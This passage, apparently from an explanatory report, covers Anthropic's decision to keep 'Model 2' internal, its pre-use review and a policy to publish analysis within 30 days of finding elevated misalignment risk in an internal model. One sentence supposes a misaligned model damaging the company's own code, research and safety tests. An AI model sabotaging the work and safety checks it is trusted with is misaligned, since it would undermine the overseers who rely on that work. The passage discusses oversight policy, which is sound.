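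Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, as Anthropic has already done with Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release the model but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the model may still work on the company's own code, research and safety tests, where a misaligned system could do the most damage. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

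Internal use therefore needs its own approval. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it internally and tried it first in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz notes that this review was much shorter than the later one and consisted mostly of discussions among senior staff. Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. That period starts only once Anthropic has made this determination, so employees who think a model has become too dangerous must first convince the company.
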